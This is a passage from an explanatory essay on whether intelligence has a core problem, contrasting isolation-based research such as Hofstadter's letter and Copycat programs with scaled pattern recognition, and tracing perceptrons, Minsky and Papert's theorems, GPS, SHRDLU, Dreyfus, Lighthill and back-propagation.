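# Is there a core problem of intelligence? Isolating an essence versus scaling pattern recognition

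## Two research strategies and the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as reading, planning or holding a conversation. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how to build them. Some look for a core problem, a single problem whose solution would yield most of what we call intelligence. Their usual method is isolation, stripping away everything but the supposed core and studying it in a small setting. Others rely on pattern recognition. They build systems that learn from examples to map inputs, such as images or text, to labels or predictions, and improve them mainly by scaling, which means adding computation, data and adjustable parameters.

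The difference is easiest to see in a single ability, letter recognition. People who can read will usually identify an A in a typeface they have never seen, even if it has no crossbar or its strokes don't join.

### One letter, two ways of working

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, used the letter A as his test case. Hofstadter (1982) argued in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* that no finite set of geometric settings could produce every possible A and nothing else. Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) asked in *Letter Spirit* what the "conceptual essence" of the lowercase a is, and answered that a letter consists of roles. The roles in a b, for instance, are a post on the left and a bowl on the right. Each role is an idea of what a stroke should be like and how far a designer can stretch it before it stops counting as a post or a bowl.

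They first hoped to write a program that designed full typefaces as complex as Helvetica. That proved too hard, and they thought the detail would obscure the question they cared about. So they dropped curves, tapering strokes and every other continuous quantity. This left a grid of 21 points, three across and seven down, with 56 short line segments that are either on or off. Researchers call a small artificial domain like this a microworld.

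McGraw and Hofstadter (1996), in *Emergent Letter Perception*, described the part of the program that recognises letters. Many small procedures, running in a partly random order, glue neighbouring segments together and then break the shape into parts at its weak joints. Other procedures label the parts ("tall", "straight", "left side"). The labels activate roles, the roles compete for parts and sometimes take a segment from a neighbour, and the filled roles activate whole letters until one letter wins. The program correctly identified 76.6% of 544 grid letters. Thirty-five people, told to answer as quickly and accurately as they could, identified 80.1%. The program did better than the people on 388 fairly ordinary letters (93.8% to 85.0%) but worse on 156 stylised ones (51.4% to 65.4%). A grasp of the essence ought to help most with stylised letters, so this is a mixed result for the theory,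 although the program's errors did resemble human ones (a correlation of 0.89 over the whole set).

The other strategy begins with a collection of fonts and a neural network, which is a large mathematical formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, and nobody has to define letter parts such as the crossbar.

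The important test of a trained network is how well it handles cases outside its training examples, which researchers call generalisation. *GlyphGAN* (2019), which describes a system that generates fonts, includes a simple test of this. A network trained on the 26 capitals in nine tenths of 6,561 fonts correctly classified 98.27% of the training letters and 93.26% of the letters in the remaining fonts. Accuracy tends to fall further when the training data is narrow. The network in *Artificial Neural Network Based Optical Character Recognition* (2012) learned from standard templates of capitals and digits. It scored 100% on those templates and 85.83% on ten simple, new fonts, and adding ten more stylised fonts to the test lowered the rate to 75%.

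More parameters do not by themselves guarantee better generalisation. In *Learning Typographic Style*, Baluja (2016) trained networks to decide, given the letters B, A, S and Q from one font, whether a fifth letter came from the same font. He used about 200,000 examples from 10,000 fonts and tested on 1,000 font families that were not in the training data. His seven best networks had between 52,612 and 925,352 parameters and scored between 88.2% and 91.1%, with the largest network scoring lowest. Guessing would give 50%.

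McGraw and Drasin (1993) made an early direct comparison of the two approaches in *Recognition of Gridletters*, testing a recogniser with hand-written features against small neural networks on grid letters. The hand-built program won by a modest margin. They also predicted that neural networks would be unable to design whole alphabets in a consistent style until someone built a network that does analogy. That now looks too pessimistic. Baluja trained networks to draw missing capitals from the same four letters, and an outside rater accepted 12 of 16 generated R's as replacements for the originals. *GlyphGAN* produces complete sets of capitals in matching styles, though the styles no longer matched when its training set was cut to ten fonts. Neither system has a component designed for analogy, but neither worked on grid letters, where style lies in the choice and arrangement of parts and there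 are no serifs or stroke weights to copy. These two results therefore don't refute the prediction as it applies to grid letters.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers and a set scoring method. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one from 250 images of text, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the font's family, size, style and colour. They tested 15 vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and answer in words. Such models transcribe text almost perfectly, and 13 of the 15 got the colour right at least 89% of the time. But the best score on style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) was 33.6%, when random guessing would score 25%. In one family of models, a version with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than one with 7 billion. Further training on 3,000 artificial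 examples helped a small model a lot, except on style, and Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the gap to missing training data. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of images that carry one text in the outlines of the letters and a second in the shading. At full resolution, most of the six models tested read the outlined text about as well as people do but almost never recovered all of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines became illegible and the models read the shading with high accuracy. This suggests that they could recognise the shaded letters but that legible outlines interfered. Such results are part of the dispute over whether these systems have understanding, meaning a grasp of how something works that allows correct answers in changed and unfamiliar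 conditions. The exact meaning of the word is also disputed.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI "needs to solve the core problem" may mean that intelligence has a simple core, that isolating the core is a better research strategy than scaling, or that a particular candidate is the core.

Hofstadter's candidate for the core of intelligence is the ability to extract the gist of a situation, which he called the key to analogy and "indeed, to all intelligence" in *A Review of Mental Leaps*. His research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, gives the same importance to an abstract kind of "seeing", by which a person recognises a mess in a friend's romance much as they recognise one on the back seat of a car. The review criticised Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, who wrote *Mental Leaps* and also study analogy, for paying no attention to gist.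 So even people who agree that analogy deserves close study can disagree about what is essential in it.

Others choose not to look for a core of intelligence but do not deny that there is one. The New Atlantis quotes two of them on why they did not follow Hofstadter. David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, wanted to build systems that do something and doubted that theories of cognition were the quickest way to do that. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said that he thought Hofstadter "was tackling a really hard problem" and that he had wanted an easier one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, did deny that there is a core, holding that no single principle explains intelligence.

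David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined the claims in another way. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*, Marr (1977) urged researchers to isolate problems and solve them one by one, but he saw no reason why even the separate parts of vision should all rest on one theory.

Separating these claims matters because the same evidence can bear on them differently. The failure of one proposed core is only weak evidence against the existence of a core, since the next candidate may be right. If a scaled system succeeds, that counts against isolation as a strategy, but it is much weaker evidence against the existence of a core, because training may have produced something simple inside the network that nobody has yet extracted and written down.

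### Marr's two types of theory

Marr's essay provides the most useful vocabulary for the first claim. He divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of the computation, which specifies what the system computes and why, and an algorithm, which specifies how. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics determines the answer, but there are several ways to calculate it. The Fast Fourier Transform does so serially, while optical methods use coherent light to do it in parallel, and the choice between them depends on the hardware.

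Marr says that a problem that divides in this way has a Type 1 theory. He prized such theories because once someone has worked one out, nobody has to do it again. One of his examples is Berthold Horn's method for recovering an object's shape from its shading. A Type 1 theory has to do more than state a goal. Marr points out that "Take the opponent's king" defines the aim of chess but is hardly an adequate account of the problem of playing it.

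Some problems may have no such theory. A Type 2 theory describes a large number of processes acting at once, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr's leading candidate for such a problem was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids flaps about in a fluid under many influences. Only a few of these influences matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some influences, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising work he knew of simulated the whole process in detail and let it run until the chain settled. He added in a footnote that the two types are the ends of a spectrum.

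Nobody can be sure in advance which type of theory a problem has, and failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there is none. Marr thought that most AI programs up to then amounted to Type 2 theories, and he worried that the many small decisions any working program requires could hide the key to a clean theory. He thought this risk was greatest when researchers tackled a high-level problem before anyone had the concepts to state it. He also criticized Type 2 programs that performed badly, since a Type 2 theory's "only possible virtue might be that it works".

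Marr also warned about the opposite mistake, which is to accept a clean theory that predicts very well but misdescribes what is going on. His example came from his own field. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics, roughly the distribution of brightness over single points and over pairs of points. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself then found patterns that differ in their pair statistics and still look the same. Marr's rival account was an untidy collection of procedures for grouping the marks in an image, which he conceded was less attractive. He suspected that English syntax might be a similar case, with rules closer to wired-in conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words than to deep principles of intelligence.

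In these terms, to hope for a simple core is to hope that intelligence as a whole has something like a Type 1 theory. A large trained network is, for now, a Type 2 result. Such a result can still be valuable if it works, but Marr's worry about buried theories applies to the network with some force, because its decisions are encoded in millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose.

### Neats and scruffies

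In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers used a cruder pair of labels for their differences, "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted programs based on explicit theory, above all formal logic, while scruffies accepted collections of ad hoc routines as long as they worked. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, places the scruffy centre at Yale, with Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, and names John McCarthy at Stanford as perhaps the most identifiable neat. It is unclear who coined the terms. In a newsgroup thread titled *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (1996), Drew McDermott of Yale recalled that people always credited Abelson, and another contributor replied that Abelson had credited Schank.

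The split between neats and scruffies is a poor match for the split between isolation and scaling. Scruffies wrote their routines by hand, and hand-written routines do not improve when someone adds data and computation. Schank, the best-known scruffy, was also searching for essentials when he proposed a small set of primitive actions for describing every act. (Marr thought a coarse catalogue of actions useful but could not believe the reduction.) Hofstadter and McGraw isolated a problem very strictly, yet their program runs on many small procedures that fire partly at random. A modern neural network mixes the two styles in another way, combining a training rule that fits in a few lines of mathematics with messy trained parameters.

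The entry *neats vs. scruffies* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, notes that the dispute conflates two issues. One is whether programs should reason the way people say they reason, and the other is whether logic should take priority over looser methods that draw on experience. A researcher could take either side on each issue without having a view on whether intelligence has a core.

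### What to ask of a proposed core

Marr wanted to judge AI research by asking which problem it had isolated, whether there was a clean theory of that problem, and, failing that, how well the program worked. To judge attempts to isolate a core of intelligence, we need to adapt his list and ask what the researchers named as the core, what they left out in order to study it, what worked outside the small setting, and what scaled systems later did on the same tasks.

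When researchers simplify a problem to isolate its essence, they may remove the part that makes it difficult. Hofstadter and McGraw left low-level vision out of letter recognition because they considered it a distraction from concepts. Yet the models that İncidelen and colleagues tested could recognise the letters in both layers of an image but failed to separate one layer from the other.

The comparison with scaled systems is also limited, because a high score shows that a network can do a task but is little evidence of how it does it. A network trained on thousands of fonts could reach 93% accuracy whether or not its parameters amount to something like Hofstadter's roles.

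## Perceptrons, the blocks world and symbolic problem solving

The two strategies first competed for researchers and money between about 1957 and 1974. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed machines that learned to classify patterns from examples. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote programs that solved problems by rearranging symbols, and Marvin Minsky's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a related approach. By 1970 the symbolic programs had most of the money, and many people greatly overestimated the scope of a correct mathematical proof, believing that it ruled out Rosenblatt's approach.

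### The perceptron and its learning rule

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine with three stages. Light falls on a "retina" of sensory points, each either on or off. Each association unit receives signals from some randomly chosen points and fires if their total reaches a threshold. The association units feed response units, and the response with the strongest total wins. Experience changes only how strongly each association unit counts towards a response. Rosenblatt used random wiring because he assumed that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth, and Rosenblatt (1962) still called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the participants, reports that the hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 sensory points, 512 association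 units and 8 responses.

Rosenblatt tried several learning rules. In the simplest modern version, x₁, x₂ and so on are the outputs of the association units, each 0 or 1, and w₁, w₂ and so on are adjustable weights. The response is 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If the response is correct, nothing changes. If it is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every active unit and lowers θ by 1. If it is 1 and should be 0, the rule does the reverse. Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, corrections like these will reach such a setting after a finite number of steps. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it was later proved.

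Rosenblatt simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer and reported that the results confirmed his main predictions. He calculated that a system with several thousand association units would almost never confuse squares with circles. He also acknowledged the method's limits. A perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if it was on the left and its shape if it was on the right, but an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because the answer depends on a relation between two objects. He thought handling such relations would require a system "more advanced in principle".

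### Exclusive-or

The standard example of a perceptron's limits is exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron whose inputs connect directly to one response can compute it only if the weights and threshold meet four conditions.

| First input | Second input | Correct response | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
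| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last row, so no weights will work. If the learning rule starts with everything at zero and goes through the four cases in order, it soon repeats the same cycle of weights on every pass.

One extra unit between the inputs and the response solves the problem. Each input connects to the response with a weight of 1, and the response has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit, called a "hidden" unit, fires only when both inputs are on and connects to the response with a weight of −2. One input alone produces a total of 1, which is above the threshold, while both together produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it.

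Researchers in the early 1960s knew that hidden units could do this, but they lacked a good rule for training them. When the response is wrong, the simple rule adjusts the weights that lead directly into the response unit, but it cannot be used to identify which hidden unit should have behaved differently.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, set out to find the limits of perceptrons in general. One of Rosenblatt's full perceptrons can compute exclusive-or if its random wiring happens to supply an association unit for each of the two points and a third that fires only when both are on, so exclusive-or alone would not have settled much. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) therefore asked how much of the retina a single association unit has to cover. They defined the order of a perceptron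 as the largest number of points on which any of its association units depends.

A perceptron needs only a low order to recognize some properties of a whole figure. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, and a perceptron can test for this with units that each check three points. If two points belong to the figure and a point on the line between them doesn't, the figure isn't convex. So the difficulty isn't simply that perceptrons combine local evidence about global shapes.

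Parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even, is the worst case. To compute it, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that depends on every point of the retina.

1. Any unit that depends on k points is equivalent to a weighted sum of detectors, each of which fires when a particular set of at most k points is all black.
2. Shuffling the points does not change the parity. Averaging the weights over every possible shuffle therefore gives another perceptron that works, and its total depends only on m, the number of black points.
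3. The number of firing detectors of size j is the number of ways to choose j points from m, which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The whole total is then a polynomial of degree k at most.
4. That total must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

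On the Mark I's 400 points, one unit would need 400 connections. Its actual units had 40 at most.

The theorem about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, can be proved with almost no algebra for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small patch of the retina. The proof uses a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another, and a short upright at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both uprights go up, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving either upright down connects everything, so either move alone must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so if both uprights go down, the two increases add up and the total is higher still. But now the top bar is loose, and the perceptron wrongly accepts the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert also proved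 that for units that can draw on points anywhere, the order that connectedness requires grows without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100, some units would have to depend on many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert were also unimpressed by the guarantee that the learning rule eventually succeeds, since a machine with a finite number of settings could also succeed by trying them all. They wanted to know how fast it learns. For some patterns, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. They argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", though they did not object to machines that learn. This claim is more interesting than the one about exclusive-or, and researchers still argue about how much structure a learner needs.

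None of the theorems rules out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such a network can compute parity with only a few connections per unit. It takes the exclusive-or of pairs of points, then of pairs of the results, and so on, reducing 400 points to a single answer in nine rounds. All Minsky and Papert offered about training such networks was "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

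### Intelligence as search

Newell, Shaw and Simon instead proposed search as the core of intelligence. In their view, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators that turn one state into another. Solving it means searching for a sequence of operators that leads from start to goal. They presented a program that searches this way as a theory of human problem solving (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958). The theory makes testable predictions about which problems a person will solve and how long each will take.

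Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The program separated knowledge of a subject from means-ends analysis, a method meant to work for any subject. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operator that tends to reduce differences of that type. If the operator does not apply to the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it does.

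The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces one of the program's small logic puzzles, which is to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R".

1. The two main parts are in the wrong order. GPS finds a rule for swapping them and gets "if not P then Q, and R".
2. The left part now contains an "if", where the goal has an "or". GPS tries a rule that trades "or" for "and", but the rule doesn't fit an "if" statement. Making it fit would be no easier than the problem GPS already has, so it drops the attempt.
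3. It tries a rule that trades "if" for "or". This one fits, and gives "P or Q, and R".
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives "Q or P, and R", which is identical to the goal.

GPS set up 16 goals along the way, and its method let it avoid listing every expression that the rules could produce. However, people had already chosen the notation, written the rules and decided which differences mattered. If much of the intelligence lies in those choices, GPS had isolated the easier part. Newell and Simon later made one of the clearest claims in AI that intelligence has a core. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, they proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

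### The case for microworlds

Minsky and Papert also worked with symbols, but they doubted that a uniform method would get far without a lot of knowledge. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) preferred toy blocks and children's stories to the puzzles, games and theorems of earlier research. They thought that vision, learning and language all depend on building and changing symbolic descriptions. They also pointed to learning from a single statement, which the gradual adjustment of weights doesn't explain well. A child told just once that elephants in Brazil have two trunks may indignantly correct you a year later.

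In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) defended starting with microworlds so simplified that almost any statement about them would be false of the real world. (ARPA, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, was the laboratory's main funder.) Minsky and Papert compared microworlds to the idealised models used in physics. Students of mechanics begin with frictionless planes and perfectly rigid bodies, which do not exist, and learn principles that carry over to real objects. They hoped to build up a collection of microworlds and learn how to use them together.

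Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the most impressive program of this kind, SHRDLU, between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated arm above a simulated table of blocks and pyramids and conversed about them in typed English. In Winograd's best-known demonstration, the first command was to pick up a big red block. SHRDLU's grammar routines identified the sentence as a command and "a big red block" as its object. Other routines turned that phrase into a small search program, which looked through a list of everything on the table for something that was a block, red and big. The word "a" meant that any match would do. (When the next command was to grasp "the pyramid", SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which one.)

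SHRDLU then worked backwards from the goal, much as GPS did. To pick up the red block, SHRDLU had to grasp it, which required its top to be clear. A green block was on top, so SHRDLU found an empty space, moved the green block there, grasped the red one and raised the arm. It also kept a record of its goals, so it could explain a move by naming the goal it served.

Winograd's SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and planning in one program, which was new and looked like real progress on language. But the program had a complete list of everything in its world, and nothing happened there that Winograd had not provided for.

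### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the comparison with physics was wrong. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that a microworld is not a small piece of the real world. The world of business or of the theatre is a special area within ordinary life, and people understand it using what they already know about that life. SHRDLU's blocks have no such background. A user could tell the program that he owned certain blocks, and it would answer questions about which ones were his, but "own" was only a tag on an object, with no connection to buying, lending or theft.

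A physicist who has ignored friction knows what is missing and can add a term for it, but nobody knew what to add to the blocks world to represent ownership, let alone everything else that people know. Winograd himself later came to accept much of Dreyfus's view.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus had also complained that researchers counted any early success as progress towards intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Papert attacked the paper in a long memo, and in 1967 Dreyfus, who had been scornful about computer chess, lost a game to an MIT program. The defeat was embarrassing but did not answer the objection, because chess is also a closed world with a complete list of pieces and rules.

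In Britain the challenge came from James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics whom the Science Research Council had asked for an outside opinion. He described his survey as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Ten choices at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to go through them. A program that works on a table with a few blocks has far fewer possibilities to check.

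AI researchers already knew about the explosion. Minsky's group at MIT had noted in a statement of its research aims that the space of possible solutions to an interesting problem is usually enormous. Their answer was to use knowledge to avoid most of the search. If a program can rule out half of the ten choices at every step, the same computer finishes in a little over a day. If it can identify a state that the solution must pass through at the halfway point, it can search for two ten-step sequences instead and finish in about 20 seconds. GPS looked for subgoals for this reason. This is a good answer, but somebody has to supply the knowledge, and in the 1970s that meant writing it by hand for each new subject.

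Other replies concerned what AI was for. The council published Lighthill's survey with several comments in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In one of them, Christopher Longuet-Higgins defended the field for what it could contribute to the study of human thought. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill had cited many authors but no specific papers, and argued that problem solving is a subject in its own right, whether or not it has applications or resembles what brains do.

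*Perceptrons* had dismissed experiments that ignored the limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". This was awkward for Minsky and Papert, because Lighthill and Dreyfus were making a similar complaint about symbolic programs.

### How the theorems became a refutation

Perceptron researchers had answers to Minsky and Papert. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He admitted that "no existing Perceptron can even begin to compete with a mouse", but said the simple perceptron was only a first step and that the interesting machines would have more layers. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had also built learning networks, told Olazaran that the theorems were good mathematics about machines much simpler than the ones his group was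 using.

These answers had little effect, partly because hardly anyone was left to argue for them. Widrow had moved into signal processing by the mid-1960s, after failing to find a good way to train networks with several layers. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and turned to a symbolic robot project. Rosenblatt carried on but died in a boating accident in 1971.

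Money was part of the dispute from the beginning. The Office of Naval Research supported Rosenblatt and publicised his work in 1958, which led to newspaper headlines about a thinking robot and annoyed his rivals. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere, and that he and Papert began to work out the theory then. Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind their book, *Perceptrons*. A former official recalled that the Navy office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's money went to symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never got a large grant from it. According to the same official, Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out.

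So the book was only one cause of the collapse. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress, was a product of symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own funding and authority. Once symbolic AI dominated, people treated results about networks with one layer of weights as if they applied to all neural networks. Minsky encouraged this reading at least once, when he told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and "our book put a stop to those".

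Olazaran goes further and holds that nothing in the technical arguments made the outcome compelling, which seems too strong. The theorems were true, and the lack of a training method for hidden units had already driven good researchers out of the field. It's also unclear what more money would have achieved. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. But none of this justified concluding that networks with several layers would never work, although funders and researchers acted as if it did.

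### What multi-layer training changed

Back-propagation overcame the obstacle. Several people discovered it independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It replaces each unit's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. A computer can then work backwards from an error and calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

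Suppose both inputs to the exclusive-or network above are on and the output is too high. The hidden unit's connection to the output has a negative weight, so more activity in the hidden unit would lower the output. The method therefore strengthens the connections from the inputs to the hidden unit. In this way, training can produce a "both on" detector that no one designed by hand. In Rosenblatt's design the association units were fixed, so their random wiring limited what a perceptron could learn.

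Minsky insisted in a later online comment that back-propagation refuted none of the book's theorems. He was right, since they are mostly about whether suitable weights exist for a given type of network, and a new way of finding weights doesn't change that. He added that the method can get stuck on settings that are better than nearby ones but not the best. Parity is still a hard case. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that when a network has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of many inputs, the error gives almost no guidance about which way to adjust the weights.

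The judgement that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile turned out to be wrong. This took a long time to become obvious, because large networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1969 or 1986. Neural networks did not take over image recognition until after 2012.

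## Copycat and analogy

In the early 1980s, shortly before back-propagation revived interest in neural networks, Hofstadter began work on Copycat, a program that answers puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" His doctoral student Melanie Mitchell wrote the program. Hofstadter used letters only as a convenient material for studying analogy-making, which he considers the core of cognition. Some forty years later, researchers gave the same type of puzzle to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Letter-string puzzles are therefore one of the few tests that have been used on programs from both research strategies.

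### Recognition as analogy

In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter claims that every concept is a bundle of analogies and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to the next. Cognitive scientists usually treat analogy as a reasoning technique that people sometimes use to solve a problem, which he thinks greatly understates its role. One of his examples is the word "shadow". Deserts lie in the rain shadow of mountain ranges, and the daughter of an Olympic swimmer may compete in her mother's shadow. A tree that keeps snow off the ground leaves a green patch, which he calls a snow shadow. Most people have never heard that phrase but understand it easily, because they can map the new case onto ones they know.

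Hofstadter applies the same idea to ordinary recognition. Each new dog looks at least slightly different from every dog you have seen before, so to recognise it you have to match it with a stored category that it fits only approximately. Hofstadter counts any such inexact match as an analogy. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition therefore describes a continuum from recognising the colour red to recognising the irony of a surgeon dying of the disease she used to cure.

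This makes the two research strategies harder to separate. A neural network that labels photographs also matches new cases to what it has learned from old ones, so on Hofstadter's definition its work falls at the low end of the continuum. He and the people who scale up such networks would then disagree mainly about how far up the continuum these methods can reach.

Counting all inexact matching as analogy also makes it almost true by definition that analogy is everywhere in thought, and a programmer learns little from that about what to build. The thesis has more content if the same mechanism operates at both ends of the continuum, but that would have to be shown. Hofstadter allows that his view may be too ambitious and "somewhat wrong", and remarks that many good ideas start out too broad.

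### Why letter strings

Copycat was an attempt to supply the mechanism. In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of a 1995 book, Hofstadter and Mitchell insist that the program is about "fluid concepts", meaning concepts that bend to fit a situation, rather than about letters or even analogy. They wanted to study these concepts in a domain free of other complications. Like Minsky and Papert before them, they took physics as their model, and in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) call the world of letter strings "frictionless".

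Each ingredient stands for something more general. The relation between a letter and its successor stands for any relation between different things, such as "friend of" or "employed by". A run such as abc stands for any group held together by such relations, like a neighbourhood or a workplace. Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that sameness plus one other relation allows an inexhaustible variety of structures. They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that letters spell, and arithmetical facts such as t being eleven places after i.

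If abc changes to abd, most people change ijk to ijl. They describe the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and apply that description to the new string. The rule "replace the rightmost letter by d" fits the example just as well and gives ijd, but few people find that answer appealing.

Applied to iijjkk, the usual description gives iijjkl, which looks clumsy because it splits a pair. Most people answer iijjll instead. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's terms, the concept "letter" has slipped to "group of letters" under pressure from the doubled letters. Their theory is largely about such slippages and what makes one natural in one context and bizarre in another.

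The xyz puzzle adds an obstacle, since z has no successor. Most people treat the alphabet as a circle and answer xya. The designers ruled that out to study what happens when an obvious approach fails. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, lists several replies that people then give, including xyd, xyy and xy. She singles out wyz as a real insight. It treats the two strings as mirror images, with abc at the start of the alphabet and xyz at the end.

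### The parts of Copycat

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts called the Slipnet. It includes the 26 letters and ideas such as "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation level, a number that represents how relevant it currently seems. Active concepts pass some activation to their neighbours and gradually lose their own. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can slip to the other.

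Some links change length during a run. The link between "successor" and "predecessor" is labeled "opposite", and so is the link between "left" and "right". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shrink, so one reversal makes others more likely. Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed "depth", ranking "opposite" above "successor" and "successor" above the letter a. Deep concepts stay active for longer and resist slipping, on the theory that good analogies preserve deep features while shallow ones change.

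The strings sit in the Workspace. At first the program records only what each letter is, which letters are neighbours and which are at the ends. It then builds bonds between neighbouring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges between letters or groups that play the same role in different strings.

As in the grid-letter recogniser, small procedures do all the building. In Copycat they are called codelets. One might check whether two neighbouring letters are consecutive in the alphabet, and another might estimate whether a bond between them is worth having. The program picks the next codelet to run from a pool by a weighted random draw. If a codelet finds something promising, it adds another to the pool to look more closely. Several interpretations therefore develop side by side, the better ones faster, and no central procedure directs them. Mitchell compares this to ants looking for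 food, most of which follow strong scent trails while a few wander at random.

A number called the temperature, from 0 to 100, measures how little coherent structure the program has built so far and controls how random the program's choices are. If one letter has twice the weight of another, a codelet picks it twice as often at a middling temperature. At a very high temperature the odds are close to even, and at a very low one they are much higher than 2 to 1. One way to get this effect is to raise each weight to a power that grows as the temperature falls. Weights of 2 and 1 then give even odds at a power of 0, 2 to 1 at a power of 1, and 16 to 1 at a power of 4.

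### One run on xyz

Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, published in 1989, show the program reaching wyz.

1. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets bond neighbouring letters and build a bridge from the c in abc to the z in xyz, because both are rightmost. The temperature falls to 76.
2. The bonds activate "successor", which sends out codelets to look for more of the same. They group abc, and then xyz, as sequences that rise from left to right. Another codelet describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
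3. Every letter now has a counterpart and the temperature is almost zero. The program tries to apply its rule and fails, because z has no successor.
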